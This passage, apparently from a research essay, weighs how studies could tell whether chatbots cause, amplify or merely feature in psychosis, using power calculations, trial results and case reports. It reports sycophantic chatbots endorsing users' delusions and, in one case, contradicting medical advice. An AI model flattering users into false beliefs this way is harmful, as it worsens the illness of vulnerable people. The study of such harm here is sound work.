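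OpenAI's weekly count of 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is more than 130 times the 4,100 new cases expected by chance, but this ratio doesn't measure ChatGPT's effect on risk. OpenAI's count includes false alarms and people who have been ill for years, while an incidence rate counts only first diagnoses. About 1% of the 12.2 million people in the Ontario study received a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. If the same share of ChatGPT's users had such a disorder, that would be 8 million people, and OpenAI would reach its count if 7% of them showed signs in a given week.

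We can learn very little from the similarity between the Vanderbilt rate of 0.013% and OpenAI's 0.07%, because the two rates have different denominators and cover different periods. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) nonetheless write in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* that the Vanderbilt rate "converges with" OpenAI's.

### How many people a causal study needs

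To find out whether chatbots raise the rate of psychosis, researchers could follow a group that uses chatbots and a group that doesn't, and count first episodes in each. The earlier formula for comparing two rates gives the size each group needs for 80% power.

| Rise in first episodes | People per group, followed for a year | Expected cases in the two groups | Extra cases a year among 800 million users |
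|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2 million | 1,650 and 1,810 | 21,000 |
| 50% | 295,000 | 78 and 118 | 106,000 |
| 100% | 88,000 | 24 and 47 | 213,000 |
| 400% | 11,000 | 3 and 15 | 851,000 |

Current donation panels are too small to separate harm from illness that would have come anyway. In a panel of 1,252 people, like the one in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of health advice, one first episode would be expected every three years. Longer observation helps because new cases keep appearing, but a panel of 10,000 split into two equal groups would have to be followed for 59 years to detect a 50% rise in first episodes.

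Researchers might be able to use linked health records to tell harm from illness that would have come anyway. The Ontario researchers used seven administrative databases. A population of 12.2 million, split evenly between users and non-users, would be large enough to detect a rise of about 10% in a year. But health records don't normally show who uses a chatbot, so researchers would have to add that information from a survey or from the companies.

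Some effects are too small even for this method. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling by early 2026, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). If chatbots had caused 300 first episodes in a single year among 800 million users, the incidence would have risen by only 0.14%. Chatbots could therefore harm hundreds or even thousands of people without a visible rise in national statistics.

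A large panel also can't establish whether chatbot use causes illness or illness causes chatbot use. Suppose that 10% of people use a chatbot heavily, but 20% of those in the early stages of psychosis do. Heavy users would then have 2.25 times as many diagnoses per person as everyone else, even if chatbots had no effect. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, finds a correlation between problematic use and mental health symptoms, but it could arise in the same way. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring chatbot use long before the first symptoms, and dated chat histories would help them do so.

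Even a well-run study would not identify which individuals a chatbot had harmed. If heavy use raised the rate by 50%, two thirds of the first episodes among heavy users would have happened anyway.

### Studying people who are already ill

A case-control study starts with patients and compares their past chatbot use with that of similar people who are well. This design needs far fewer people because nobody has to wait for a rare illness to appear. Researchers used it with 429 sick infants to measure RotaShield's risk.

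Suppose that 30% of healthy people are heavy chatbot users and that heavy use raises the risk of psychosis by half. About 39% of patients would then be heavy users. To detect this difference with 80% power, researchers would need about 420 patients and 420 controls, or about 270 patients if they recruit four controls for each. At the pooled incidence rate, a region of 1.4 million people, such as central Denmark, would have about 370 new patients a year.

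The result depends on drawing controls from the same population as the patients. If researchers recruited patients from clinics and controls from Prolific, the controls would probably use chatbots more than the general public, which could hide a real effect. Patients who blame a chatbot may also remember their use differently from people who have never thought about their own. Chat histories would help only if both groups were equally willing to share them.

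A self-controlled case series uses only people who became ill and compares each person's risk at different times. Researchers might divide each patient's year into periods of heavy and light chatbot use, then check whether illness began during the heavy periods more often than expected from their length. Because each person is compared only with themselves, anything that stays the same all year, such as genes or childhood experiences, can't bias the comparison.

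If heavy use takes up a share f of the time and multiplies the risk by R, the share of illnesses that begin during heavy use is:

fR / (fR + 1 − f)

If patients used AI heavily for a quarter of the year and this didn't affect their risk, 25% of their illnesses would begin during periods of heavy use. If heavy use raised the risk by half, the share would be 33%. Detecting that increase would take about 220 patients, and detecting a doubling of the risk would take about 70.

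The method works best for a sudden event after a dated exposure, such as a seizure after a vaccination. Psychosis has no clear starting date, and sleeplessness or mania can increase both chatbot use and the risk of psychosis in the same week. Researchers could ignore chatbot use in the month before diagnosis, but they might then discard the weeks when the chatbot caused the harm. Studying suicide requires a modified version, because a person who has died has no later periods of use.

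### Using releases as experiments

A better comparison would use changes in exposure unrelated to the user's health. In an A/B test, a company could give a new model to a random half of a group of users and make the other half wait four weeks. Early psychosis then couldn't explain a difference in chatbot use between the two halves.

Detecting a 50% rise in first episodes over four weeks would require about 3.8 million people in each half, or just under 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in total. The company would also need access to their diagnoses, and many people don't see a psychiatrist within a month of falling ill. If it counted users whose messages showed signs of illness, it would need about 112,000 people in each half to detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.105% in one week. But a model that led people to talk more about their existing delusions could raise this count without making anyone ill.

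Sometimes a company releases a model in stages for its own reasons, for example in one country before another. Researchers can compare the change in illness rates where the model is available with the change over the same weeks where it isn't yet. This accounts for seasons and news coverage that affect both places, but it fails if their illness rates were already changing differently before the release.

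No such comparison was possible after the release of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because everyone received it within two days. Among 500 million weekly users, about 1,500 would have had a first episode of psychosis during the four days it was in wide use, even without the update. Most of the Vanderbilt cases came after GPT-4o's release, but chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of the problem probably grew over the same period. Bergson and colleagues accept that their design can't establish causation.

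### What randomised trials have measured

Randomised trials avoid reverse causation by assigning people to a chatbot. The largest recent ones lasted only a few weeks and mostly measured common outcomes, such as loneliness. The last column of the table gives the lowest rate of a harm that each trial had an 80% chance of detecting, assuming the harm never occurred in the comparison group. With two equal groups, this rate is roughly 8 divided by the number of people in each group.

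| Trial | People | Length | What people received | Lowest detectable harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT, 2025 | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or one of two voices | 2.4% |
| Oxford and UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | 1,996 | 4 weeks | A chatbot that sought or avoided a relationship | 1.0% |
| Oxford and Stanford, 2026 | 1,364 | 3 weeks | A sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | 2.3% |
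| Stanford, 2026 | 625 | 2 weeks | No AI for two weeks or for one day | 2.5% |

In the running example, at most 0.28% of users would be affected over four weeks, even if they were different people each week. All four trials would almost certainly have missed a harm that rare. Together, they would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of including a single first episode of psychosis.

The best-known trial, by OpenAI and MIT, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and assigned them to one of nine combinations of voice or text and conversation topic (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). People who used it for longer ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so loneliness could have led to heavier use. On average, participants became slightly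 less lonely and also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

The second row refers to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025). They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it friendlier or more distant, and people talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. The friendlier versions had no discernible effect on mental or social health. But they made people 6 points out of 100 sadder when the week's conversations ended, and raised their belief that AI is actually conscious by 5 points. That belief was common in the Human Line Project's accounts of harm, although most people in the trial still rejected it.

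Participants in the four-week trial could press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation, and they used it only for technical problems. Since 1,996 people started the trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.15% on the rate of reported harm. User reports are a poor measure of delusion reinforcement, though, because users may welcome it.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied something closer to the mechanism behind delusion reinforcement. People who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used a neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They were not significantly more certain of their own views. This is some evidence against the idea that flattery steadily makes everyone more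 certain of their beliefs, but it is limited because the chatbot kept no memory between conversations and the topics were ordinary dilemmas.

*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that few studies compare using a chatbot with not using one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid regular ChatGPT users to stop and blocked 36 AI services in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for two weeks than in the group that stopped for one day, while general emotional state did not change significantly. The loneliness result needs confirmation because the effect was a third of the size the trial was designed to detect, and because 86% of the two-week group finished compared with 74% of the others. Someone who depends on a chatbot to discuss a conspiracy may also refuse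 to give it up for $40 a week.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between people who used a companion chatbot for three weeks and people who played word games.

### From small changes to rare harm

Trials can be much smaller if they measure how strongly people hold a belief instead of counting delusions. Researchers need about 390 people per group to detect an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power.

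A change that small could still matter. Suppose that the strength of people's conviction in some false belief follows a normal distribution, and that the top 0.07% are in serious trouble. If a chatbot shifted everyone upwards by 0.1 standard deviations, the share above the same threshold would rise to 0.10%. A shift of 0.2 would almost double it, to 0.14%. These figures hold only if everyone shifts by the same amount. A chatbot could instead badly harm a few people and leave most unchanged, and the average would then barely move.

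*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule while interacting with an AI agent. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer. The experiment shows that ordinary agreement can raise confidence in a wrong idea. However, a puzzle has none of the emotional weight of a delusion, and its solution is easy to accept once somebody reveals it.

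Researchers could assign people at high risk of psychosis to their usual chatbot or to a more cautious one, but they couldn't ethically assign anyone to a chatbot they expect to make that person worse. In the earlier example's high-risk group, where 2.1% are affected each week, a one-week trial would need about 2,200 people for each chatbot to detect a halving of that rate. Morrin and colleagues suggest supervised experiments, with people who have agreed to take part in research, that vary how sycophantic a chatbot is and how it ends a dangerous conversation.

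### Cause, amplifier or subject

Researchers disagree about whether chatbots cause delusions, amplify them or merely feature in them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* makes the formal argument for causation by simulating a perfectly rational user. The user updates a belief correctly after each reply, but can still become very confident in something false because the chatbot tends to agree with whatever the user already thinks. Forcing the chatbot to state only facts makes this less common but does not prevent it, perhaps because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which facts to mention. The simulation shows that a user need not be ill or irrational to spiral into a false belief, but it can't measure how often this happens to real users.

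There are also patients whose illness seemed to begin with chatbot use, such as the one in *You're Not Crazy* and three of the 28 at Vanderbilt. These cases make causation plausible, but with 4,100 first episodes a week, some will follow heavy chatbot use by chance.

The evidence for amplification is stronger. *The Dynamics of Delusion* tested two statistical models on the chat logs of people who had reported harm. One assumed that the user's delusional messages influenced the chatbot's later messages but not the reverse. The other allowed influence in both directions and fitted the logs much better. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs, so the chatbots did more than repeat the users' messages. But the logs came from a few people selected because they were harmed, and a worsening illness could also make one delusional message follow another.

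Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a user's vulnerability combines with a chatbot's sycophancy and invented facts, which would explain why the same reply harms one person and not another. This also fits the case in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, where a chatbot supported a man's delusions and contradicted medical advice during an episode that drugs had helped bring on.

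Sometimes AI is only the subject of the delusion, as it seemed to be for the Vanderbilt patients with no documented chatbot use. Some of those patients may have used a chatbot without telling anyone, but a mention of AI in a patient's notes isn't enough to show that a chatbot caused the illness. Earlier generations had similar delusions about radio and television.

These views predict different outcomes, so researchers could test them against one another. If chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people, first episodes should become more common. If they mostly worsen symptoms, first episodes might hardly increase, but people who are already ill would relapse more often or need longer hospital stays. If AI merely features in delusions, the content of delusions would change but the amount of illness would not.

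A study that counted only first episodes could therefore miss most of the harm. Relapses are also much easier to study because they are common. If 30% of patients relapsed within a year, a trial or a well-matched comparison would need about 160 patients per group to detect a rise to 45%, instead of 295,000 members of the general public.
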